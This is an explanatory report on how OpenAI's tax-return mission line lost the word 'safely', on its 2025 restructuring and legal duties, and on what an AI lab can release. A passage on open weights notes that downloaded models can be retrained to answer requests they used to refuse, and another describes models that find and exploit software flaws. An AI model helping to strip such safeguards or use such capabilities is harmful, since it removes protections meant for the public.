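# OpenAI's mission statement, the word "safely" and the sharing of AI breakthroughs

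## Which documents state OpenAI's mission, and what can an AI lab share?

The artificial intelligence developer OpenAI described its mission without the word "safely" in a tax return that its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed on 17 November 2025. Its returns for the two previous years had included the word. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the change in February 2026 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, did so the same month in an essay that the university republished as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

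OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### OpenAI's structure

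OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, presented this in *The OpenAI Mission* mainly as a way to raise more capital. In a restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit side became OpenAI Group PBC, which now builds and sells the models.

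A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. According to Ebrahim, it must also issue a benefit report every year, but its board decides how to weigh the competing interests and what to put in the report. Investors pressed for the change. The older arrangement capped their profits, and the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt if it had not converted to a business with ordinary shares. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI gave up that plan after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

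When the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, through a special class of stock (Class N). Ebrahim writes that the nonprofit's board "has given up nearly three-quarters of its control", which is true of its equity but not of its power to choose who runs the company.

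The same people fill most of the seats on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics wrote, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Kolter chairs the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a model's release.

### Where the mission appears

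OpenAI states its mission in at least four kinds of document, and different people can change the text of each.

A certificate of incorporation is the legal document that creates a corporation and states its purpose. Delaware authorities received OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015) on 8 December, three days before OpenAI announced itself in *Introducing OpenAI*. A non-stock corporation has no shareholders but can have members. OpenAI's members are its directors, who elect themselves and their successors to the board and approve amendments to the governing documents, according to its tax return for 2024. Delaware's attorney general, who under state law represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries (in this case all of humanity), is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

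OpenAI Group has its own certificate, which states the company's mission in Article III. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which settled the terms of the restructuring with that state, the company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to change that article for as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N stock. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to any change in the company's mission.

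Form 990 is the annual return that a US tax-exempt organisation files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the public can read it. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's archive of these returns, has OpenAI's for every year from 2016 to 2024. The IRS asks each filer to describe its mission briefly, and OpenAI's answer is the mission line whose wording caused the stir. Willison copied the line from all nine returns into a version-tracking tool of the kind programmers use for code, which shows each edit as a deletion or an insertion. The accounts in these returns cover only the nonprofit, which is very small next to the company it controls. For 2024, the nonprofit reported one employee and revenue of $691,271.

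An accounting firm in San Francisco prepared OpenAI's 2024 IRS return, which includes the mission line. The Audit Committee of the nonprofit's board, which consists only of independent directors, reviews and approves the form, and every director receives a copy before filing. Altman then signed the return, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true, correct and complete to the best of his knowledge. OpenAI mentions no separate vote on the mission line in its description of this procedure, and the same people can change the wording the next year without amending the certificate of incorporation.

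Each return is labeled by the year it covers, so the one Altman signed in November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring, is the return for 2024. But Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, once calls it "the 2025 form". The last return whose mission line includes "safely" is OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023.

OpenAI is the only author of the Charter, which it published on its website in April 2018 after gathering comments from people inside and outside the organisation. The Charter contains the mission sentence, the definition of AGI and a set of commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In 2025 OpenAI promised California that the new company would publish the Charter, and it promised Delaware that the company would use the Charter's principles in carrying out the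 mission. Edits to the Charter are not among the changes that require 21 days' notice to California's attorney general.

Lawyers also use the word "charter" for a certificate of incorporation. The California Attorney General's memorandum uses both senses. The "OpenAI Charter" in paragraph 4 is the 2018 statement of principles, while the "PBC Delaware charter" in paragraph 19 is the company's certificate of incorporation, which contains Article III. A report that OpenAI has "changed its charter" could therefore mean that somebody edited a web page or that the nonprofit approved an amendment to the certificate of incorporation.

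The rest are ordinary web pages and executives' posts, which OpenAI can replace at any time without filing anything, so their wording has varied considerably. An early page, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, gave its mission as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits widely. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever used the present mission sentence but defined AGI as "automated systems", where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". More recently the pages have agreed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission in April and attached five principles (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability), which OpenAI (2026) repeated in its public policy agenda in June. In the autumn the OpenAI Foundation had the same mission on its site.

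Readers can easily mistake a post for a more formal document. Euronews (2026) compared Altman's principles with the Charter as two versions of one document, though Altman does not mention the Charter in the post or withdraw it. He does promise that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

Two other documents concern the mission but fit none of these kinds. One is the nonprofit's application for tax exemption, in which OpenAI described its purpose and research plans to the IRS. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* brought the application to light. The other is a public report on progress toward the mission, which the company must issue at least once a year under the agreement with California. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the first report would soon be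 due.

### What an AI lab can share or withhold

OpenAI has removed more than the word "safely" from its mission line. In its returns for 2016 and 2017, it also wrote that it wanted to share its "plans and capabilities" openly, but it left this out from 2018 on. Such a promise is hard to assess without knowing what a lab can share. A lab can share at least seven things, and people tend to use the word "release" for all of them.

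A hypothetical AI lab has trained a model called Heron. During internal tests, Heron proves an old conjecture about prime numbers and turns out to be very good at finding unknown security flaws in the software that hospitals use.

The proof is a finding that the lab can post online, and mathematicians can check it line by line without using Heron or knowing how it works. The flaws are also findings, but the lab may well treat them differently, for instance by reporting each one privately to the company that makes the software. Publishing a finding does not oblige the lab to publish anything about the system that produced it.

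The method is how the lab made Heron so capable, such as a new technique for rewarding a model when it makes partial progress on a long argument. If the lab describes the technique in a paper, another developer with enough computing power can try to train a similar model. The lab could publish either the technique or the proof without the other. A finished proof seldom reveals how the model that produced it was trained.

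Code is the software that implements the method. A paper can explain a method clearly but leave out the many small settings that make it work, so other teams need months to rebuild it. Having the code shortens that time, but they must still gather data and pay for the training run. A lab can also publish only some of its code, such as the program that checks Heron's proofs, and keep the training software private.

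Training produces a model's weights (or parameters), the large set of numbers that determines how the model responds to an input. A lab that releases open weights lets anyone download those numbers, run the model on their own machines and modify it, for example by training it to answer requests it used to refuse. The lab cannot recall the copies. However, having Heron's weights does not give someone the method, the training code or the data.

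With hosted access, the lab keeps control of the weights. Users send requests to Heron over the internet and get answers back, and the lab can log or block requests, close accounts or shut the service down. The lab can also limit access. Under restricted access, only selected or vetted users can work with the model. In a staged release, the lab moves from smaller to larger versions or from few users to many, and watches for harm along the way. OpenAI did several of these things in 2024. It reports in its return for that year that it let experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias test its video model Sora, and that it offered a smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, free of charge. It uses a separate term, iterative deployment, for its policy of releasing successively stronger systems so that it and society can learn from each.

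A lab can also share the fact that a capability exists. It could announce that Heron finds flaws in hospital software without naming any flaws or letting anyone outside use the model. Competitors would then know that this is possible, and hospitals would know they had reason to hurry with their updates. Or the lab could use Heron internally for a year and tell nobody. OpenAI announced a similar capability on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* disclosed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could with the right tools find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

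Finally, safety findings are what the lab has learned about how Heron fails, how people might misuse it and how well its safeguards work. Labs often collect these in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. A lab can publish a system card without releasing the model, and vice versa. Labs can also publish safety findings as research papers. In 2024 OpenAI shared two on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Outside organisations can produce safety findings too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four of them (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

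So the lab can decide on each of the seven separately, but some decisions have side effects on the rest. Crediting Heron with the proof also discloses that Heron can prove such things, so a lab that wants to hide the capability has to withhold the proof or be vague about its source. A detailed system card may contain hints about the method. Releasing the weights has the widest side effects, because any firm with suitable servers can then offer hosted access to Heron whether or not the lab does, and outsiders who experiment with the model may discover the flaw-finding ability even if the lab never mentioned or noticed it.

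## When did the mission include the word "safely"?

OpenAI used the word "safely" in the mission line of its tax returns for only two years, 2022 and 2023. A related phrase, "safe AI technology", appeared in every return from the first, for 2016, through 2023. OpenAI removed both in the return for 2024.

### Six wordings in nine returns

Form 990 has a box for the mission on each of its first two pages, and OpenAI enters the same text in both. The table lists the versions of that text, based on Willison's copies and the returns themselves.

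| Return for | Main clause | Words about safety | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | (original wording) | (original wording) |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Same | Nothing | Building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing "plans and capabilities" |
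| 2020 | Same, but only "benefit humanity" | Same | "OpenAI believes" | "as a whole"; "We think" |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "mission" (for "goal"); responsible deployment; a "profound, positive impact on the world" | "digital intelligence"; "most likely"; helping the world build safe AI |
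| 2022, 2023 | Same, but "safely benefits humanity" | "safely"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "safely"; "(AI)"; "our goal" | "the companys goal" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | "ensure"; "artificial general intelligence"; "all of" | "safely"; safe AI technology; responsible deployment; freedom from financial need; wide and even distribution |

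Gioino's article in Fortune lists six wordings of the mission statement. One is the original, so there were five revisions, although the headline refers to six changes in nine years.

OpenAI's revisions for 2018 and 2020 did not change the safety wording. For 2018 OpenAI cut its promise of openness. For 2020 it made a small edit, changing "We think" to "OpenAI believes" without adjusting the next verb, so in that return OpenAI "believes" in the importance of AI "and want to help" make it safe.

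OpenAI rewrote much more for 2021. Its goal changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying the technology itself. Willison also sees more confidence in the main clause, where "benefits humanity" replaced "most likely" to benefit humanity. OpenAI may have added the phrase about responsible deployment because it now had something to deploy. In 2020 it had begun to let approved developers build its language model GPT-3 into their apps, and according to its return for that year, it reviewed every app before launch. OpenAI wrote in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024) that it learned from this first product how much safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the lab.

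### "Safe" and "safely"

OpenAI added "safely" to the mission line in its return for 2022, along with two trivial edits, and did not change the line for 2023. The line had more safety wording in those two returns than at any other time. "Safe" described the technology OpenAI wanted to develop, "responsibly" described how it would deploy that technology, and "safely" described how AI would benefit humanity.

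The word "safely" was in two of the eight earlier returns, not in "every IRS filing previously", as Gioino writes. All eight did include "safe AI technology", so Gioino is right that OpenAI removed all the safety language from its mission line. Ebrahim (2026) is more careful about the dates and attributes the wording with "safely" to OpenAI's filing for 2022. "Safely" was a recent addition, and OpenAI deleted a much older commitment to safe AI along with it, so the usual account that OpenAI deleted one word that had always been there is wrong on both points.

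OpenAI's officers sign each return many months after the end of the year it covers. They signed the 2018 return in November 2019, the 2020 return in November 2021 and the 2023 return on 13 November 2024. If the 2022 return followed the same schedule, OpenAI added "safely" to the mission line around November 2023, a year after launching ChatGPT, and removed it two years later.

OpenAI's original goal did not include the word "safely" either. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI quotes its 2015 goal as advancing digital intelligence "in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without being constrained by a need for financial return. The mission line in its 2016 return opens with nearly the same wording, and the next sentence adds that OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI. The 2015 goal does not mention safety, but it is only one sentence, and the founders may have written about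 safety elsewhere that year.

### What else did OpenAI remove?

In its return for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement from 63 words to 13. It dropped the safety wording and two ideas that had been in every return since the first.

One was that it would pursue its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI used this phrase in 2015, before any of the safety wording appeared in the returns. By 2023 it was an odd description of the whole enterprise. OpenAI had estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise around $10 billion to build AGI, and it had set up a company that gave investors and employees a capped share of profits. The nonprofit kept the phrase in its returns for another five tax years, which it could defend because it had no shareholders itself and the company's profits were capped. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, so deleting the phrase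 arguably made the mission statement more accurate, though less ambitious.

The other was that the benefits of AI should be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI did add "all of" before "humanity", which partly expresses the same idea, but a benefit can reach everyone and still be very uneven. If AI made a few thousand people immensely rich and saved everyone else an hour a week, it would benefit all of humanity, but hardly anyone would call those benefits evenly distributed.

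From 2021 to 2023 OpenAI's mission was to "build" AI of a certain kind, and now it is to "ensure" an outcome. Read literally, the new mission is a larger task, because OpenAI would fail at it if somebody else's AGI harmed people. OpenAI could also succeed at it without building AGI.

The old wording, with "safely", covered how OpenAI got to the result, while the new wording covers only the result. An aim to benefit all of humanity arguably already rules out AGI that causes a catastrophe, but it less clearly rules out taking risks that people happen to survive. If a dam's builders skipped the inspections and were lucky, the dam could still supply a whole valley with power for decades. The valley would benefit, but nobody would say that the builders had provided the power safely. Whether the change in wording makes any legal difference is a separate question.

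The rest of the form still refers to safety. In the account of its programmes, just below the mission box on the second page, OpenAI writes that it formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 in recognition of the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", the phrase it deleted from the mission line. The account ends with the aim of developing "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI for the benefit of all humanity. Gioino's statement that OpenAI removed "all references to safety" from the form is therefore true only of the mission line.

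The closing words about safe and effective AI may have been left in by accident, since they also appear in the previous year's return, for 2023. Whoever prepared the new account seems to have started from that text and replaced "OpenAI" with "OpenAI Foundation" in several places. The "OpenAI Scholars" programme became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", and the nonprofit, previously described as the governing body for all of OpenAI, became the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit itself.

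The passage about the committee cannot be a leftover of that kind, because the committee did not exist in 2023. Somebody wrote it for the new return using the old mission. Perhaps they wrote it before the mission line was changed, or perhaps nobody saw a conflict. The form does not look like the product of a systematic effort to remove the word "safely".

### Did the tax return catch up with the Charter?

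The mission statement in the return had already appeared in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, with a definition of AGI in the middle of the sentence. Apart from the definition and the abbreviation, the only difference is that the return leaves out the apostrophe in "OpenAI's mission", a mistake that dates back to the 2016 return.

This suggests an innocent explanation. The tax return's wording may just have been out of date until somebody replaced it in 2025 with the mission that OpenAI used everywhere else.

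There is decent evidence for this. Brockman and Sutskever gave the mission in the Charter's form in 2019. OpenAI's return for 2020 already described the mission in two ways. The mission line was about digital intelligence and safe AI technology, but the account of OpenAI's programmes gave the mission as developing AGI "that benefits humanity". On 28 October 2025, the day the restructuring closed, the chair of OpenAI's board gave the mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Altman signed the return with the changed mission line three weeks later. Although that return covers a year that ended long before the restructuring, its first page has the nonprofit's new name and the Foundation's web address. The people who prepared it were therefore already updating the form to match the new structure, and the mission line may have been one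 more item to update.

In a December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote "We rephrased our mission" in a passage about 2019, but the Charter already had the new sentence about a year before that. The company said it planned at the time to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits with the world, and that the words changed "to serve the same goal".

Other statements from OpenAI don't mention the rephrasing. On the page about its structure, OpenAI says it was founded in 2015 and then immediately gives the current mission sentence, as though the sentence dated from that year. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that the mission had remained constant. That is defensible if the mission is the general aim of making AI good for humanity, but the wording has changed.

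OpenAI sometimes included safety in the new version. When it announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in 2019, it described its overall mission as ensuring "the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". Brockman and Sutskever's post, whose mission sentence omits "safe", came out the same day. OpenAI's leaders evidently treated the two wordings as interchangeable at the time.

Gioino presents the quotation about rephrasing as OpenAI's response to the deletion, given when the company announced its restructuring. The post is from 27 December 2024, when the restructuring was still a proposal, and the quoted passage refers to 2019. OpenAI published the post nearly eleven months before Altman signed the return without "safely", so it cannot be an explanation of that return. Gioino also quotes the post to show that OpenAI "still uses safety language" about its mission online, though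 the post predates the deletion.

The timing also weakens the explanation that the form merely caught up with the Charter, because OpenAI had plenty of earlier opportunities to copy the Charter's sentence into its returns. The 2018 return, available on Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists the Charter's release first among the year's achievements, but its mission line still gives the old goal of advancing digital intelligence. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, signed the return in November 2019, after the board's finance committee had a chance to review it. This could be inattention, since finance staff and accountants prepare tax returns and may well copy much of the text from the year before.

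OpenAI edited the line in each of the next three returns, from 2020 to 2022, so inattention is a poor explanation for the changes. The 2021 revision brought the line somewhat closer to the Charter by replacing "goal" with "mission" and referring to AI that "benefits humanity". The 2022 revision moved it further away by adding "safely", which is not in the Charter's mission sentence. Altman signed a return with that wording on 13 November 2024. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its post that it had rephrased its mission in 2019, and quoted the version without "safely".

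On the tax return, OpenAI copied only the mission sentence and left out the sentence about building safe AGI that accompanies it elsewhere. In the Charter, the next sentence says that OpenAI will attempt to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. The 2019 version that OpenAI quotes in its post includes a similar sentence. The IRS asks for a brief description, but OpenAI had used two or three sentences in earlier years, so it had room for one about safety.

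The Charter is therefore a good explanation of where the new wording came from, but it does not explain why OpenAI gave up the commitments that had accompanied the old wording, or why it waited more than seven years. The restructuring seems the likelier occasion, since the return came three weeks later and already used the nonprofit's new name. That would explain the timing without showing that anyone wanted OpenAI to care less about safety. Ebrahim's statement that OpenAI "had dropped its commitment to safety" from its mission statement is accurate for the mission line, but it would be too strong as a claim about OpenAI's commitments in general, because the Charter still contains several safety commitments.

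### The principles of April 2026

In the post with his five principles, Altman uses the same mission sentence as the Charter, but the commitments around it are different.

The largest difference concerns rivals. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

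If OpenAI came to believe in December 2026 that a competitor was ahead of it and had a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2028, that would meet the suggested trigger. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the competitor shared its values and took safety seriously, and the Charter doesn't provide for an outside judge. If OpenAI decided that the competitor did, the two would have to negotiate an agreement, perhaps one under which OpenAI lent the other lab researchers and computing power. OpenAI has made a firm promise about what it would do, but it has a great deal of freedom to decide when the conditions hold.

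Altman's principles contain no such promise. The nearest thing is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), safety or society "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than the Charter in one respect, since OpenAI only expects to collaborate and does not commit to giving up the race. But Altman imagines that OpenAI might have to hold back its own work even when it was in the lead, while the Charter's pledge applies only if somebody else is ahead.

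Altman also leaves out the Charter's sentence that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee must when managing a child's money. In the Charter, OpenAI connects this duty with a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit. Altman writes more loosely that OpenAI is committed to "doing our part to make the future better than the past" and that it deserves an enormous amount of scrutiny. He also omits the Charter's clause about publishing research.

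Some of the Charter's ideas remain in the five principles, and one has become more prominent. OpenAI promised in 2018 to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and resisting the concentration of power is now the first principle. Altman goes further than that promise, saying that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone.

The post also discusses safety. Under empowerment, Altman accepts a responsibility to minimise harm, including catastrophes, "local harms" and corrosive effects on society. He says OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as it gets more evidence. Under resilience, he gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, which would require defences across society, and says OpenAI should quickly use models with strong hacking skills to help secure critical infrastructure. He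 adds that OpenAI must also "make safe systems" and work on technical alignment. He can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience".

The words "safe" and "safety" appear three times in the post and eight times in the Charter, which is less than half as long. The count is crude, since Altman also writes about harm, risk and caution, but the emphasis did change. In 2018 OpenAI treated safety mainly as a property of AGI that research had to secure and a race could endanger. In 2026 Altman puts more weight on society's ability to cope with each new generation of models, and on giving users as much freedom as OpenAI reasonably can.

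OpenAI has not replaced the Charter with these principles. It still had the Charter on its website after Altman's post, introduced in the present tense: "Our Charter describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission." Six months before the post, OpenAI had also made promises about the Charter to two attorneys general. Critics rely on the Charter too. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cites it as evidence that OpenAI's competitive and financial goals come second to its charitable purpose.

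The Charter still stands, including its pledge to assist a rival. But OpenAI now has two published sets of principles for the same mission, and it doesn't explain in either which has priority if they conflict. If a careful competitor were about to build AGI, an executive could cite the Charter as a reason to stop competing, or Altman's post as a reason to keep going and collaborate where necessary.

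### The return for 2025

The OpenAI Foundation is still a nonprofit after the restructuring and still files returns, so Gioino is mistaken in saying that the return for 2024 was the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status.

News of the next return came on 4 December 2026. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief item from a Chinese news outlet, reports that the return listed the Foundation's assets as about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The return for 2024 had listed $14.7 million. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the new figure into $140.2 billion of equity in the for-profit business and $26.8 billion of rights to its shares.

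Neither article quotes the mission line, and the returns in ProPublica's archive run only from 2016 to 2024, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has changed the wording again. TMTPost reports a spokesperson's remark that the shares will support the Foundation's mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, but this is a paraphrase in Chinese and doesn't show the exact wording. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), from March 2026, is better evidence. It gives the Foundation's mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". If the Foundation used the same sentence in its return for 2025, "safely" is still missing.

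## Did removing the word weaken OpenAI's legal duties?

Removing "safely" from the tax return probably did not, by itself, loosen any duty that a court could enforce. The duties of OpenAI's directors come mainly from two certificates of incorporation, the nonprofit's and the company's, and from what OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware during its October 2025 restructuring. But in that restructuring, OpenAI also gave up a contract that committed its business to "safe" AGI and put this mission ahead of profit in every decision. The attorneys general secured a narrower rule to replace it, covering only safety and security.

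### The purpose clause

The purpose clause in OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation gives the charity's "specific purpose" as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It adds that the technology will benefit the public and that nobody will gain privately from the corporation. The clause does not mention safety or AGI. Another article "irrevocably" dedicates OpenAI's property to the same purposes, so the clause limits what the directors may do with the assets.

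In August 2017, OpenAI sent California a copy of this certificate with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it used to register as a charity in the state. On the form, OpenAI described its main activity in the same words as its mission line, including the wish to help the world build "safe AI technology". The attached certificate, OpenAI's founding document, does not mention safety.

OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the new purpose in its April open letter: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The mission line for 2024 matches this legal purpose, while the lines with "safely" do not. This further supports the innocent explanation that somebody was tidying up the form.

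The purpose clause has legal force. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case that Not For Private Gain cites, the court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Any action they took that clearly threatened those goals would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. An attorney general can sue to enforce this duty on behalf of the public.

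### What weight does the mission line have?

The IRS prompt, as it appears on OpenAI's return for 2020, is "Briefly describe the organization's mission or most significant activities". Because of the "or", a charity could list its activities and leave out its mission. The answer is also only a description. When Altman signed the return for 2024 under penalty of perjury, he declared that it was true but did not promise that OpenAI would stick to the mission in it. Ebrahim's description of the forms as a way for nonprofits "to signal their missions to the world" seems about right.

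For tax exemption, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation matters more than its mission statement. A US charity must have a founding document that limits it to charitable purposes, and it must operate within those limits. OpenAI's 2015 certificate includes an article written to meet the first requirement. OpenAI applied for exemption on 1 September 2016, and the IRS granted it two months later. Shortening the mission statement would be unlikely to put the exemption at risk unless OpenAI's activities also changed.

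However, the mission line could matter in court as evidence. Judges in both states read a certificate of incorporation much as they read a contract, according to Not For Private Gain. Delaware judges follow the plain meaning of the words and look at outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous. California judges are somewhat more open to outside evidence and will consider it if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably have.

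If a judge had to decide whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" when OpenAI develops it recklessly but nothing goes wrong, OpenAI's old tax returns might help show what it meant by the phrase. The returns for 2019 and 2020, the years on either side of the amendment, both include "safe AI technology" in the mission line. OpenAI deleted the safety wording more than five years after the amendment, so the deletion would be poor evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2020.

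Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023 is better evidence than the returns. He said that each director of the nonprofit must act to further its mission, which he summed up as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". Because he was explaining the directors' legal duties, it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that those duties never included safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and former director of OpenAI, sued over the company's shift away from its nonprofit origins. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, raised the question of whether a company must keep to what its founders said when raising donations.

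In an April 2025 court filing quoted in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote that it had had "one mission" since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. But it rejected critics' claims that its history created further obligations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They had argued that OpenAI breached a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use property only for the charitable purpose it was given for. OpenAI called the trust "purported" and wrote that the claim lacked "both factual and legal grounding". It noted that Musk was making some of the same arguments in court.

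Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026. Musk therefore failed to hold OpenAI to his account of the founding bargain, but the verdict doesn't establish that founding statements never bind. A jury can reject a claim like Musk's because nobody made an enforceable promise, because the defendants kept the promise, or because the plaintiff sued too late. Other donors would learn much about founding statements only if the jury rejected the claim for the first reason.

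The verdict also has little bearing on the certificate of incorporation. A donor who relies on old emails and announcements has to show that they amounted to a commitment, but an attorney general who relies on the purpose clause doesn't, because the clause is in the document that created the corporation. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also have written agreements they can enforce.

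### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

Under paragraph 3 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit keeps the mission "currently codified" in its certificate of incorporation. The paragraph does not mention the tax return, and the memorandum did not require OpenAI to tell the Attorney General about a new mission line on the return.

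Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice of changes to the company's mission, but it does not list changes to the nonprofit's own certificate. If the nonprofit changed only its own mission, the two missions would no longer be identical, and if the company then changed its mission to match, the nonprofit would have to give notice. Notice gives the attorney general three weeks to study the change, with experts at the nonprofit's expense if necessary, and a chance to object, but not the power to veto it. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

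Paragraph 8 matters most for safety. Directors of an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation balance three interests, which OpenAI listed in its letter to Bonta: the public benefit (here the mission), the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and those of shareholders. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The company's certificate must contain this rule. According to Harvard Business Services' *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by a firm that sets up Delaware companies, the state approved the 30-page certificate on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) confirms that it contains both the mission and the rule.

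Under paragraphs 9 to 11, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member of the board. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

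The memorandum's provisions on the Charter and the annual report are weaker. Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish OpenAI's Charter, which includes the aim of building safe AGI. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival is not legally binding, because it isn't in the company's certificate. The annual report required by paragraph 17 must demonstrate progress toward the mission. Since the mission sentence does not mention safety, OpenAI could arguably meet this requirement with user numbers and medical research.

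OpenAI accepted largely the same conditions in Delaware, including the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases. But the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission differently, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The 2015 purpose clause has "development and distribution" but not "safe", so the word must come from a later text or from the office's own reading. The department's press release cannot amend a certificate of incorporation, but Jennings is one of the two officials who would enforce the mission, and her office evidently thinks safety is part of it.

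### Can a dangerous release still "benefit" humanity?

Under paragraph 8, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not financial interests, when an issue concerns safety or security. The mission's central sentence contains no safety standard, so what this duty requires depends largely on what "benefits" means.

Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether to release a model. There is a 98% chance that the release will go well, with a gain to humanity of 100 units, and a 2% chance of a disaster, with a loss of 2,000. The expected value is the average outcome weighted by probability:

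0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 98 − 40 = +58

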